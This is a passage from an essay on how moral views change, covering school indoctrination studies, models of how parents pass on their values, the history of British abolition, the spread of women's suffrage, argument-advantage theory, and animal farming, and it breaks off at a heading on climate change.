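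Paglayan (2022), in *Education or Indoctrination?*, argues that many rulers mainly wanted obedience, and that revolts at home persuaded them to pay for schooling. Frederick II of Prussia made rural schooling compulsory in 1763. He wanted country children to learn enough religion and morals to "neither steal nor murder", but worried that those who learned too much would run off to the cities to become clerks. He had approved similar plans in 1754, after a run of peasant rebellions and before the Seven Years War began, so the 1763 law was probably not just a response to that war, which had recently ended.

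Paglayan also compared school enrolment in countries that had a civil war with countries that had not. In the 12 non-democracies where war broke out, about 20 per cent of children aged 5 to 14 had been in primary school beforehand. Twenty years later, enrolment was 11.2 percentage points higher than expected from the trend elsewhere. After a civil war in 1859, Chile's government concentrated its new schools in the provinces that had rebelled. The Chilean case is stronger evidence of cause than the cross-country figure, which comes from only 12 countries and may reflect other upheavals that often accompany civil wars.

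In an interview with UC San Diego, Paglayan says early schools tried to teach obedience by having pupils march in lines, ask permission and practise spelling words such as "duty" and "order". These practices are evidence of what rulers wanted, but Paglayan leaves open whether the schools made anyone more obedient.

### The arithmetic of a curriculum reform

Even a lesson that works takes decades to affect an electorate. Suppose that every 15-year-old in the example country, with its 60 equal adult birth years, starts learning something new this year. The first of these pupils can vote in three years, at 18. After t years, the share of voters who have had the lesson is

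(t − 3) ÷ 60

until it reaches 100 per cent in year 63. If the lesson makes each pupil 10 percentage points more likely to support some policy, support in the whole electorate rises by a tenth of that share. The last column of the table assumes instead that the effect is 10 points at age 18 and then halves every 20 years.

| Years since the reform | Voters who have had the lesson | Rise in support if the effect lasts | Rise in support if it halves every 20 years |
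|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 1.2 points | 1.0 points |
| 20 | 28% | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| 33 | 50% | 5.0 points | 3.1 points |
| 63 | 100% | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |

A lasting effect of 10 points therefore adds about a sixth of a point per year. Ordinary generational replacement added about three times as much per year to American support for same-sex marriage when the young and the old differed by 30 points on the issue.

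The OECD also reports lower turnout among the young, which slows the effect further. If people under 35 voted at two-thirds the rate of everyone else, the rise among voters after 20 years would be 2.1 points instead of 2.8.

Pupils take even longer to reach office. If they have the lesson at 15, it will be 35 years before half the members of a legislature with a median age of 50 have had it. In the US Senate, where the median age is about 65, it will take 50 years. Preparing a reform also takes time. China began planning its new school curriculum in 2001, and its provinces introduced the high-school textbooks between 2004 and 2010, as they finished training teachers.

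### New textbooks in China

The Chinese government rewrote the high-school politics course with the stated aim of giving students "a correct worldview", and introduced the new textbooks gradually. In each province, students who entered high school before a certain year used the old book throughout, and those who entered later used the new one. This allowed Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, to measure the textbooks' effect by surveying nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates about their political views.

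Students who started school a year apart or in different provinces might differ for reasons other than their books. The researchers therefore compared the difference between year groups in provinces that switched books with the difference between the same year groups in provinces that did not. An event that affected the whole country would appear in both differences and cancel out.

Students who had used the new book trusted government officials more and thought bribery less common. They considered China more democratic, but were more sceptical of free markets and unlimited democracy. These views matched the government's aims. But the book had no clear effect on national identity or on views of ethnic minorities, and attitudes to environmental protection moved slightly in the opposite direction from the one intended. These students were also less likely to have bought stocks or bonds, but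 their political activity did not change detectably. Most of them had had little chance to vote or join political organisations.

The attitudes that changed moved by about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, enough to turn an even split into one between 54–46 and 58–42. The 10-point effect in the table is therefore optimistic for most subjects. Trust in local officials is an exception, as it rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is close to 10 points. With a 6-point effect, the electorate would move 1.7 points in 20 years and 3 points in 33.

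Cantoni and colleagues offer some good evidence that the students believed their answers, rather than having only learned what to say. Nearly two-thirds of them gave local government a trust rating of 3 or less out of 5, so they were evidently willing to criticise it. The new book also had no effect on their trust in banks, charities or people in general, which suggests they were responding to its particular claims about officials.

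Fewer than one in five of the students invited took the online survey. The researchers then went to the dormitories and questioned 347 who had not replied. The effects were in the same direction as in the online survey on 8 of 12 measures, which is somewhat reassuring but far from exact agreement. We also can't easily say how other young people would have responded to the same textbooks, because Peking University's students are unusually good at learning them but also have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government. The students surveyed had left school only one to four years earlier, so we can't tell from their answers which column of the table is closer to the truth.

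### Schooling under the Nazis

Evidence from Germany covers a much longer period. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to compare Germans who grew up under Hitler with those born earlier or later. They counted people as committed antisemites if they answered 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale to three hostile questions, such as whether Jews had too much influence in the world. About 4 per cent of all respondents met this test. The rate was 5.8 percentage points higher among people born in the 1930s than among everyone else, for whom it was 3.6 per cent.

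Ageing is an unlikely explanation, because committed antisemitism was less common among people born in the 1920s, who were older still. Their lower rate is puzzling, though, because they spent more years in Nazi schools. Voigtländer and Voth found that the rate was raised among women born in the 1920s but not among men. They suggest that the most fanatical young men had volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died. As evidence, they show that fewer men of that age survived in places with more antisemitic activity.

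The Nazis also indoctrinated children outside school, through radio, film and the Hitler Youth, which older children had to join. The cohort effect was no larger in towns with more radios, cinema seats or party members, which is some evidence that radio, film and local party organisation mattered less. But school and the Hitler Youth operated everywhere, so the study can't separate their effects from each other or from those of growing up in a war. The youngest in the 1930s cohort were only six when the regime fell, so they had little or no schooling under it. The German evidence is better for showing how long childhood beliefs can last than how much lessons shaped them.

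The Nazis' message had some effect even in places with little history of antisemitic voting, but it had much more where it confirmed an existing prejudice. Between 1890 and 1912, several parties campaigned for parliament on hostility to Jews. Where those parties had won no votes, people born in the 1930s were about 4 percentage points more likely than other cohorts to be committed antisemites. The study's estimates imply a difference of about 8 points where the parties had averaged 10 per cent of the vote.

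### Civics lessons in democracies

Democracies also use schools to teach political values, usually through civics courses on how government works and what citizens should do. The classic test of these courses, Langton and Jennings's *Political Socialization and the High School Civics Curriculum in the United States* (1968), found that they made very little difference. Langton and Jennings gave American high-school students a short quiz on facts such as how long a senator serves, and asked how closely they followed politics, how much they trusted the government and whether a Communist who won an election should be allowed to take office. Students who had taken civics gave much the same answers as those who had not. Taking more social studies courses or having a teacher they rated highly made little difference either.

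Black students gained more from civics courses than white students did. Langton and Jennings suggested that the courses mostly repeated what white students had already heard elsewhere. *Testing Civics* (Campbell and Niemi, 2016) found a similar pattern with state civics exams. Requiring students to pass one to graduate had modest effects on political knowledge overall, but clearer effects among Latino students and especially immigrants, who were less likely to have learned about American government at home.

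Students can learn facts about government in school without becoming more likely to vote. From the mid-2010s, many American states required high-school students to take a test based on the one for new citizens. In *The Stubborn Unresponsiveness of Youth Voter Turnout to Civic Education* (2023), Jung and Gopalan compared states before and after they adopted the test and found no significant effect on whether young people voted.

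More education in general may not raise turnout either. Educated people vote more, but American turnout fell for much of the twentieth century while education levels rose. Willeck and Mendelberg (2022), in *Education and Political Participation*, review a theory that could explain this. If education matters mainly as a marker of social status, giving everyone more of it leaves their ranking unchanged. They find the evidence too mixed to settle whether schooling causes voting.

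Willeck and Mendelberg conclude that the amount of civics teaching matters little but the method may matter a good deal. They see promise in classes where students debate real issues or work on problems in their own community, particularly for students from disadvantaged groups. But firm evidence is scarce, even for political knowledge, which is easier to measure than most outcomes. *Associations Between Open Classroom Climate and Political Knowledge*, a meta-analysis presented in April 2026, notes that results from earlier studies of classes with open discussion vary widely, and that many of those studies found no effect.

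The most encouraging result comes from Democracy Prep, a network of American charter schools, rather than from a single course. The network makes citizenship its central purpose and has pupils campaign to get adults to vote. It admits pupils by lottery, so researchers could compare winners with losers. *Can Charter Schools Boost Civic Participation?* (Gill and colleagues, 2020) estimates that attending raised the share who later voted by about 12 percentage points. Few civics courses have pupils practise a specific act they will soon be able to perform, as Democracy Prep did.

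Tolerance seems harder to teach than participation. UNU-WIDER, a United Nations research institute, reports that civic education programmes in newer democracies had far weaker effects on basic democratic values such as political tolerance than on participation. In Kenya, however, among people who lived through the ethnic violence after a disputed election, those who had taken part in a programme were more willing to consider other groups' views than those who had not.

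American civics teaching may have changed attitudes less than the Chinese textbooks did because the American studies mostly compared students who had more of a familiar message with students who had less of it. In China, the two groups learned different things and faced an important exam on them. The word "election", for example, appeared twice in the old Chinese textbook and 120 times in the new one. A democracy that taught pupils something they had not already heard might change their attitudes more, but it might also draw more objections from parents.

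### What parents do about it

In *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (2001), Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier model how parents respond to outside influence. They assume that parents want their children to share their views and that passing views on takes effort. In their model, parents in a minority work harder at this than parents in the majority, whose children will probably pick up the same views from other people even if they ignore their parents.

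Suppose a share q of adults hold a minority view. With probability d, a child whose parents hold it takes the view directly from them. Otherwise, the child copies an adult chosen at random. The chance that the child ends up with the parents' view is then

d + (1 − d)q

If e is the corresponding probability for majority parents, the minority's share in the next generation is

q + q(1 − q)(d − e)

The group that tries harder therefore grows. If parents' effort is proportional to the risk of losing their child to the other view, for example d = 0.5(1 − q) and e = 0.5q, then with a minority of 20 per cent, d = 0.4 and e = 0.1, and the minority grows to 24.8 per cent in one generation. As it grows, its parents try less hard, and with these numbers the two groups eventually become equal in size. The model helps to explain why small religious communities can last for centuries among much larger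 ones.

Suppose that a school in this example teaches the minority's view and wins over a quarter of the children who have not taken a view directly from their parents, while the rest of that group copy a random adult as before. The chance that a child in this group adopts the minority view doubles, from 20 to 40 per cent. If no parent reacted, the view would reach 41.6 per cent of the next generation. But majority parents double their effort because this risk has doubled, while minority parents leave some of the work to the school. The view then reaches only 37.2 per cent, so the parents' reactions cancel about a quarter of what the school would have added.

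Parents sometimes resist a school's influence so strongly that it backfires. During and after the First World War, several American states banned teaching in German, which apparently strengthened the German identity the bans were supposed to weaken. In *Backlash* (2020), Vasiliki Fouka found that German-Americans who had been at school under a ban were more likely to marry other German-Americans and to give their children distinctively German names. They were also less likely to volunteer to fight in the Second World War.

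In other cases, home and school seem to reinforce each other. *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) finds that Nazi schooling increased antisemitism most among Germans who grew up in districts that were already antisemitic. The increase should have been smaller there if parents had left the teaching of antisemitism to schools. The paper also reports evidence that parents passed antisemitism to their children. In towns where the 1930s cohort contained unusually many extremists, even people born after 1975 were more antisemitic than the old election results would predict. Former pupils may therefore keep passing on a curriculum's message within their families after the government has withdrawn it.

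The Chinese study gives little sign of resistance from parents. The new textbook's effects did not differ significantly between children of Communist Party members and other students. But party membership is a rough guide to parents' beliefs, and many parents may have had no strong opinion on the subjects that changed. Bisin and Verdier's model should matter most for beliefs that parents care about deeply, such as religion, and moral reforms often challenge such beliefs.

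### The same tool for good and bad ideas

The fact that a view has won people over, in school or elsewhere, is poor evidence that it is right. A Nazi education official and someone who wrote a lesson on racial equality could both show that their pupils had come to agree with them. Cantoni and colleagues interpret their findings to mean that an authoritarian state can indoctrinate its students and that a democracy can use the same means to teach civic values.

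Teaching obedience can be benign. Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, a review of Paglayan's book *Raised to Obey*, objects that some mass protests threaten not only the people in power but also the rules everyone needs to live together. Teaching children to settle disputes by voting protects the current government, but most of them would probably be glad of the lesson as adults.

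One way to judge a teaching method is to ask whether it would work equally well for a false conclusion. Memorising a textbook for an exam would work just as well. Open discussion is somewhat safer because pupils can raise objections the teacher would rather avoid, which is a reason to prefer it even if it changes fewer minds. Discussion still isn't neutral, since somebody chooses the questions, and few parents would want a school to be so neutral that it treated the wrongness of slavery as undecided.

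Schools also tend to teach new moral ideas late, because governments mostly put into the curriculum what the people in charge already accept. Reformers usually have to win over officials, and often a majority of voters, before an idea is taught in class. An abolitionist in South Carolina in 1850 had no hope of getting a lesson against slavery into the state's schools, which taught that slavery was wrong only after the Civil War had ended it.

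## How moral arguments become law and custom

The British Parliament abolished slavery by a vote, whereas South Carolina's slaveholders gave it up only after losing a war. The central argument for abolition was nearly 150 years old when Parliament voted. Historians still disagree about why the decision came when it did, although they have studied it more closely than almost any other moral reform.

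### From Germantown to Parliament

The four settlers who protested against slavery in Germantown in 1688 appealed to the Golden Rule. They asked what could be worse for them than being stolen and sold abroad, with husbands separated from their wives and children. They also argued that anyone who thinks stealing is wrong must refuse to buy what others have stolen. According to Mueller's *Protest, 1688*, their monthly meeting sent the document to the quarterly meeting, which found the matter too weighty and sent the four men on to the yearly meeting. The yearly meeting declined to judge it. In 1696 it advised members not to encourage the import of more slaves, but did not forbid it. Quakers officially denounced slavery 88 years after the protest.

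During those years, Quaker reformers turned opposition to slavery from an opinion into a condition of membership. One of them, Benjamin Lay, had seen slavery in Barbados. At a meeting in 1738, he ran a sword through a hollow book containing a bladder of red juice and splashed the people sitting nearby. The Quakers disowned him. But in 1758 Philadelphia's yearly meeting barred members who bought or sold slaves from taking part in its business, and in 1776 it told local meetings to expel those who still refused to free theirs. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, calls this a kind of purity test. Quakers had no fixed creed and no hierarchy that could silence dissenters, so a determined minority could redefine what it meant to be a good Quaker. At first the reformers wanted to keep their own community pure rather than reform the world.

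In May 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to end the slave trade. They relied mostly on old moral arguments but brought new organisation and evidence. Thomas Clarkson travelled from port to port interviewing sailors and collecting records, which showed that the trade also killed many British crewmen. The campaigners circulated a diagram showing 454 people packed into the slave ship *Brookes*. Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, published a popular autobiography in 1789 and toured the country to promote it. In Brown's view, much of this effort went into making people face something they already knew about but preferred not to think about.

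Parliament received about 100 petitions against the slave trade in 1788 and 519 in 1792. The House of Commons voted in 1792 to end the trade gradually, but the Lords stalled, and war with revolutionary France soon made any popular movement look dangerous. In 1806, abolitionists backed a bill to stop British traders from supplying slaves to foreign colonies, which they could present as a way to weaken the enemy. The resulting law ended perhaps half or more of the British trade. The next year the Commons voted 283 to 16 to abolish the rest.

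Most abolitionists expected slavery itself to decline once the supply of captives stopped. When it didn't, they asked for a register of slaves to prevent smuggling, and then for milder treatment. According to Brown, they turned to emancipation, at first gradual and then immediate, after Caribbean slaveholders refused to cooperate with anything less. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) estimates that about a fifth of British men over 15 had signed a petition for abolition by 1833. Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act that summer.

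The terms favoured the owners. Parliament gave them £20 million, about 40 per cent of a year's government spending, or roughly £25 for each of some 800,000 enslaved people, who received nothing themselves. The Act made most of these people "apprentices", who had to go on doing the same work as before (Barnes 2017, *Counter-Revolutionary Jamaica*). Officials described apprenticeship as preparation for citizenship, but it also softened the loss to the planters. It was supposed to last up to six years, but ended after four.

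### Why Britain, and why then

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies had become less profitable and free trade more attractive. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were at least as valuable to Britain when Parliament banned the slave trade as before the American Revolution. Wyman-McCarthy (2023) reports in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that this research disproved the claim of decline, while Williams's point about free trade lasted longer. The timing alone is hard to reconcile with decline, since the campaign began when the slave trade was near its height.

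Economic change may still have mattered by giving power to different people. Figueroa and Fouka collected about 12,000 petitions sent to Parliament between 1788 and 1833, and found that parishes petitioned more as they industrialised. In the votes of 1833, members of Parliament with industrial interests were more likely to support low compensation for owners and better conditions for apprentices. Only one manufacturer in Parliament had a link to a plantation, compared with 30 per cent of members with merchant interests, 15 per cent of the gentry and 7 per cent of those with titles. But money wasn't all that mattered, because titled members were no more favourable to abolition than merchants, despite having fewer links to plantations. Titled members also used the language of harm and fairness less in their speeches, while manufacturers used it on other subjects as well as slavery. Figueroa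 and Fouka conclude that industry strengthened a group that already held liberal values and had little to lose. They found no sign that views on free trade drove the votes, which counts against what was left of Williams's thesis.

This evidence shows who supported abolition better than it explains why a campaign started in 1787, because industrialisation took many decades. Brown attributes the campaign's start to the American Revolution. American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery, and the British blamed American planters. Neither side did much about it, but their dispute turned a subject the whole elite had found convenient to ignore into a political weapon. After losing the war, Britons also argued about what their empire was for. Evangelicals who wanted to make piety fashionable and Quakers who wanted to express their identity both found opposition to the slave trade a useful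 cause. Brown does not think this made them insincere. He argues that many people had long thought slavery wrong, but that most people who think something is wrong do nothing about it.

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues in *The Honor Code* (2010) that many Britons came to feel that slavery disgraced their nation, and that workers resented a system that treated manual labour as fit only for slaves. This could explain why people with no stake in the Caribbean cared so much about slavery, but it is difficult to test. Figueroa and Fouka used trade directories to identify some signatories of an 1806 Manchester petition, and manufacturers were the largest group among those they identified. But the directories would have left out most ordinary workers.

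Ablan (2024) objects that Williams and his critics both concentrate on people in Britain and neglect resistance by enslaved people. In December 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica stopped work, and some burned plantations. The authorities suppressed the revolt and executed hundreds of people. Missionaries whom the planters had attacked returned to Britain and described what they had seen. The revolt also made slavery look expensive to defend. In 1832, Parliament reformed its elections, removing many seats that West Indian interests could buy and giving seats to industrial towns. Abolition followed a year later. The revolt and the reform came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed, but the revolt very likely made some difference.

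The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks that resistance changed what people believed as well as what they feared. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes her example of John Newton, a devout man who took part in the slave trade without scruples and looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it. Anderson thinks powerful people rarely correct their own moral errors by reflection, and need to see other ways of living succeed. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, treats the years after emancipation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experiments of this kind. Many British abolitionists had predicted that free workers would produce as much sugar as slaves, but in Jamaica many freed people preferred to farm their own plots, and sugar output fell sharply. Planters called the experiment a failure. The freed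 people were asserting that freedom meant more than working for wages on the same estate, and Anderson argues that such disputes shaped what everyone later understood by freedom. The experiments came too late to explain the 1833 vote, but they may help to explain why abolition lasted.

### Whether abolition had to happen

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that slavery might have survived into the present. He relies heavily on Brown, who told the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "actually very unlikely". Slavery had existed throughout recorded history and was still profitable, and Brown knows of no slaveholding society that simply decided to end it. He thinks other countries gave up slavery because of Britain's example or pressure from its navy and diplomats. 80,000 Hours adds that only one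 lasting campaign against slavery ever arose. If abolition had been inevitable, there should have been several independent ones.

That last argument depends on how far conditions had changed by 1787. One movement in about fifty centuries of recorded slavery suggests a chance of around 2 per cent a century. At that rate, a world without the London committee would have had only a 4 per cent chance of producing another movement by 1987. But if newspapers, petitions and elected assemblies had raised the chance to 50 per cent in each 25-year generation, another movement would have been 94 per cent likely by 1887. The record before 1787 can't show which figure is closer, and the later record doesn't help much either, because once one movement had succeeded there was no reason to start another.

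Efforts to end slavery also began outside Britain. Vermont banned adult slavery in 1777 and Pennsylvania passed a gradual abolition law in 1780, both before the London committee met. The people of Haiti freed themselves in a revolution that began in 1791, which counts against the claim that abolition depended entirely on Britain. These events weren't fully independent, since Quakers on both sides of the Atlantic wrote to each other and the American and French revolutions influenced them all. This many attempts within twenty years could mean that slavery was becoming harder to sustain, or that one unusual political crisis had spread widely.

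The philosopher Hanno Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, defends a moderate version of the older view that history tends towards moral improvement. He argues that societies keep discovering facts that undermine prejudices, trying out new ways of living and preserving what works in their institutions, so gains accumulate even if progress sometimes reverses. He does not claim that any particular reform was bound to happen. Figueroa and Fouka's findings fit his argument fairly well, because the growth of industry would have strengthened the opponents of slavery even if Clarkson had died young. But industry does not rule out forced labour, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both had modern factories and each forced millions of people to work.

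Brown says that nobody can prove what would have happened otherwise. Some campaign would probably have followed within a century or so of 1787, because many people already disliked slavery and had become much easier to organise, but it is much less certain that the campaign would have won. MacAskill's argument doesn't depend on slavery lasting forever, since even a fifty-year delay in abolition would have meant millions more people living and dying as slaves.

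### Votes for women and the spread of norms between states

Once a few countries have adopted a moral reform, others may follow without repeating the whole argument. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described this process in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). In the first stage, emergence, campaigners persuade some governments to adopt a new norm. A cascade begins when about a third of states have adopted it, including some whose support is essential to the norm. Other governments then adopt it because they want to look respectable to other states, often with little pressure at home. In the last stage, internalisation, officials and citizens take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

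Votes for women are a good test because the dates are clear. In 1893, after nearly 32,000 women had signed a petition, New Zealand became the first self-governing country to let women vote in national elections. *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (1997), by Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan, traces the reform through 133 countries from 1890 to 1990. In the early decades, national conditions such as a strong women's movement made adoption more likely. As the century went on, these conditions mattered less and what other countries had done mattered more. Finnemore and Sikkink describe this as the shift from emergence to cascade and put the turning point around 1930.

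The match is weaker in other respects. Many of the later adopters were new states, such as India, whose constitution of 1950 gave all adults the vote, so no government there had to be shamed into ending a male-only electorate. The number of states also grew so much that a third of them was a much larger number in 1960 than in 1930. Even after the cascade abroad, Swiss men rejected women's suffrage by two to one in 1959, and they accepted it by nearly the same margin only in 1971. Swiss voters knew what their neighbours had done, but the constitution required a majority of them to agree to share their power.

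The early stage can also take longer because people who accept an argument keep quiet about it. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, wrote essays against punishing sex between men but never published them. He also saw no good reason to deny women the vote, but he left them out of his reform proposals because he thought prejudice against the idea was too strong and ridicule would defeat the case for giving the vote to all men. He was probably right about the ridicule. When John Stuart Mill proposed votes for women in Parliament in 1867, decades after Bentham's death, he lost by 196 votes to 73. But Bentham's silence gained little, because Britain did not give all men the vote until 1918, in the same Act that first gave it to some women. His silence also deprived other supporters of a famous ally and made their view look rarer than it was.

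Governments may be copying an international elite, as world society theory holds. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, point out that this theory has not yet produced predictions about which norms will spread, and they offer a theory that does.

### Which arguments gain ground

Pontus Strimling and his colleagues distinguish moral arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, which matter to almost everyone, from arguments about loyalty, authority and purity, which matter mainly to conservatives. A view has an "argument advantage" if arguments of the first kind support it better than they support the opposite view. The theory predicts that views with an advantage gain support over time, and that views with a larger advantage gain it faster. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* gives euthanasia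 and a ban on pornography as examples of issues with powerful arguments on both sides, where opinion should therefore move slowly.

Suppose that a country has 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives, and half of each group supports a reform with such an advantage. In one round, 100 people in each group hear a randomly chosen person's case. Among the 100 liberals, 25 are opponents who hear a supporter, and in this example all 25 switch. Another 25 are supporters who hear an opponent, but the opponent's case depends partly on authority and purity, so only 10 switch. The reform gains 15 liberals. Conservatives find both cases equally convincing, so 25 switch each way and nothing changes. In the next round, however, slightly more of the people whom conservatives hear are supporters. The share of conservatives in favour then changes by

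dsq(l − c)

where d is the chance of hearing an argument, s the chance that it persuades a conservative who disagrees, q the liberal share of the population, and l and c the shares of liberals and conservatives who support the reform. Here that is 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.015, which is less than one conservative in a thousand. Conservatives follow liberals, but a long way behind, and they would not move at all if they never heard from liberals.

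The theory fits past trends well. In 2019 Strimling and colleagues tested it on 74 issues using 44 years of American polls. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) reports that argument advantage explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinion had changed. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* reports a correlation of 0.79 between advantage and trend for 35 policies. The 2025 study covered 33 issues in 94 societies and found a correlation of 0.63, so advantage accounted for about 40 per cent of the differences between issues. The theory was least accurate on giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, where support fell even though fairness favours equal rights. Strimling and colleagues suggest that rising immigration made people worry about its consequences, a factor the theory leaves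 out.

One weakness is that the researchers measured the advantages recently, by asking people which arguments support which views. As a view becomes respectable, people may find it easier to think of fair-minded reasons for it, so the measure would partly reflect the change it is supposed to explain. A forecast avoids this problem. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, published predictions before the next round of the General Social Survey came out, and could check 60 of them. They correctly predicted the direction of change for 68 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for a forecast that simply extended past trends and 50 per cent for guessing. Their accuracy rose to 76 per cent after they removed 14 items connected with recent events, such as the murder of George Floyd, but they had not planned this exclusion in advance.

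The sizes of the changes were harder to predict. The predictions missed by about 5.4 percentage points, compared with about 5.7 for a forecast of no change. This was a hard test, because it covered only three years and the survey had just moved from interviews to web questionnaires. The predictions run to 2030, and the recent fall in support for same-sex marriage already counts against them.

Some direct evidence supports the mechanism. Jansson and Strimling showed 375 Americans short arguments on nine issues. Arguments from harm and fairness moved both liberals and conservatives, while arguments from loyalty, authority and purity moved only conservatives. Earlier experiments had mixed results. This one measured opinions immediately afterwards, so it can't show that the changes last. In survey data, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) found that liberals who often discuss politics hold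 more liberal views than those who don't, but found little difference among conservatives. The theory predicts this pattern, although it could also arise because people with strong views discuss politics more.

The Germantown protest had a large argument advantage by this definition, but it changed almost nothing for decades. In the model, the pace of change also depends on d, the chance that people hear the argument. That chance was close to zero in 1688 and high in 1788, after Clarkson's committee had begun printing. The model leaves out money and power, so it could not have predicted that slave owners would resist abolition for another 45 years and receive £20 million in compensation.

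### When law runs ahead of opinion

Reformers don't always need majority support before they change the law. Britain stopped hanging murderers in 1965, when most people supported the death penalty, and surveys of British social attitudes didn't find support below half until 2014. The law lasted because it only required a few officials to stop carrying out executions. The American ruling on interracial marriage in 1967 was similar, since clerks had to issue licences but people who disapproved did not have to change how they lived.

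Laws that need the cooperation of many unwilling people are more fragile. The American ban on alcohol, which lasted from 1920 to 1933, passed easily, but it required millions of people to give up a habit that many police officers and jurors shared. When the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, Southern officials mostly ignored it. Ten years later, only about 1 per cent of Black children in the South attended school with white children, according to figures in Gerald Rosenberg's *The Hollow Hope* (1991). Congress then allowed the government to withhold money from segregated schools, and by 1973 the share was above 90 per cent.

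Enforcement has to outlast the opposition. The US Constitution gave Black men the vote in 1870, and they used it in large numbers while federal troops protected them. After the troops withdrew, Southern states introduced literacy tests and poll taxes. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. Britain's ban on the slave trade might also have failed if Parliament had relied on fines, but in 1811 it made slave trading a serious crime, and it paid for a naval squadron off West Africa for decades. When Parliament passed the act abolishing slavery in 1833, it compensated slave owners, which was unjust to the people they had enslaved but gave the owners less reason to resist.

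### Farmed animals

The campaign against factory farming is at a much earlier stage. Bentham compared animals with slaves in 1789, writing that the question was not whether they could reason or talk but whether they could suffer. Farmers and fishers now kill more than 80 billion land animals and far more fish each year for food. Brown considers meat the best modern analogy for slavery, since people know the practice is cruel but continue because everyone else does. He would not be surprised if people in 30, 50 or 120 years found our behaviour incomprehensible.

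Activists have studied abolition as a model. Anthis and Anthis (2017), in *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement*, applied its history to the campaign against animal farming. In both cases, the moral argument appeals to harm and is much older than the campaign, and the suffering takes place out of sight. Voters sometimes support reform, as in 2018, when about 63 per cent of Californian voters approved a law against selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces. Such laws resemble the attempts in the 1820s to make slavery milder, which led to demands for abolition when the planters refused to cooperate. But if farmers do cooperate, better conditions might satisfy the public and leave the industry in place.

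Public support is also weaker than it first appears. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, 47 per cent of Americans said they supported a ban on slaughterhouses. When the research group Rethink Priorities later presented the arguments for and against a ban, support was 16 to 20 per cent, and only 8 per cent among people who expected to have to explain their answer. In 2022 about 63 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to end factory farming. Gallup found that 5 per cent of Americans called themselves vegetarian in 2018, about the same as in 1999.

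The differences between slavery and the treatment of animals mostly make change harder. Few Britons owned slaves, and giving up slave-grown sugar was a small sacrifice, but most voters eat meat every week. Animals also can't write an autobiography, sign a petition or organise a strike. If Anderson and Ablan are right that resistance by the enslaved did much to end slavery, the animal movement lacks one of the main causes of abolition. The moral-argument model may also predict poorly here, because most of its successes are on issues where people could change their minds with little sacrifice. Its clearest failure was on immigrants' rights, where many people feared they would be worse off themselves.

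Cheap substitutes could remove most of that cost. They could also create a wealthy industry with no stake in livestock, much like the manufacturers in Figueroa and Fouka's account. But livestock farmers have political power too, and Italy and several American states have already banned the sale of meat grown from cells. People may also value meat for reasons other than taste and price.

The argument against eating animals has a discouraging history. The Indian emperor Ashoka restricted the killing of animals in the third century BC, and Buddhist and Greek writers argued against eating them in ancient times. Objections to slavery had a similar record of failure in 1780, when change was about to begin. But arguments that fail for two thousand years usually keep failing, and a campaigner has no reliable way to tell in advance whether this one will be an exception.

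## Problems that may come due before opinion has moved

If opinion on farmed animals takes another century to change, an enormous number of animals will suffer in the meantime, but people will still be free to stop farming them. Other problems have deadlines, and opinion may change only after they pass. Much of the carbon dioxide that people release while they argue about climate change will stay in the air for centuries, and a company that loses control of a powerful AI system may be unable to regain it.

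### How far an idea gets in ten years

In the slow version of the Bass model, with p = 0.001 and q = 0.1, it takes 46 years for half the population to accept an idea. Only 0.6 per cent accept it after five years, and 1.7 per cent after ten. A government that had to decide within ten years would have almost no public support for acting on the idea.

Few ideas start from nothing, however. The table keeps the same p and q but starts counting when some people already hold the view.

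| Share already convinced | After 5 years | After 10 years | Years until half are convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 1.7% | 46 |
| 1% | 2.3% | 4.3% | 39 |
| 10% | 16% | 24% | 21 |
| 30% | 42% | 54% | 8 |

Convincing the first tenth of the population takes about 25 years, and convincing the next four-tenths takes only 21. Early campaigning can therefore matter a great deal even if the polls hardly move. If 1 per cent of people already agree at the start, the process takes seven fewer years.

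Nobody knows in advance which values of p and q will fit a new political idea, so it might spread much faster than this. The starting share also depends on how the idea is stated. Most people may already agree that a problem is serious while hardly any accept a particular sacrifice to solve it, and a decision usually depends on support for the sacrifice.

### Climate change since 1896

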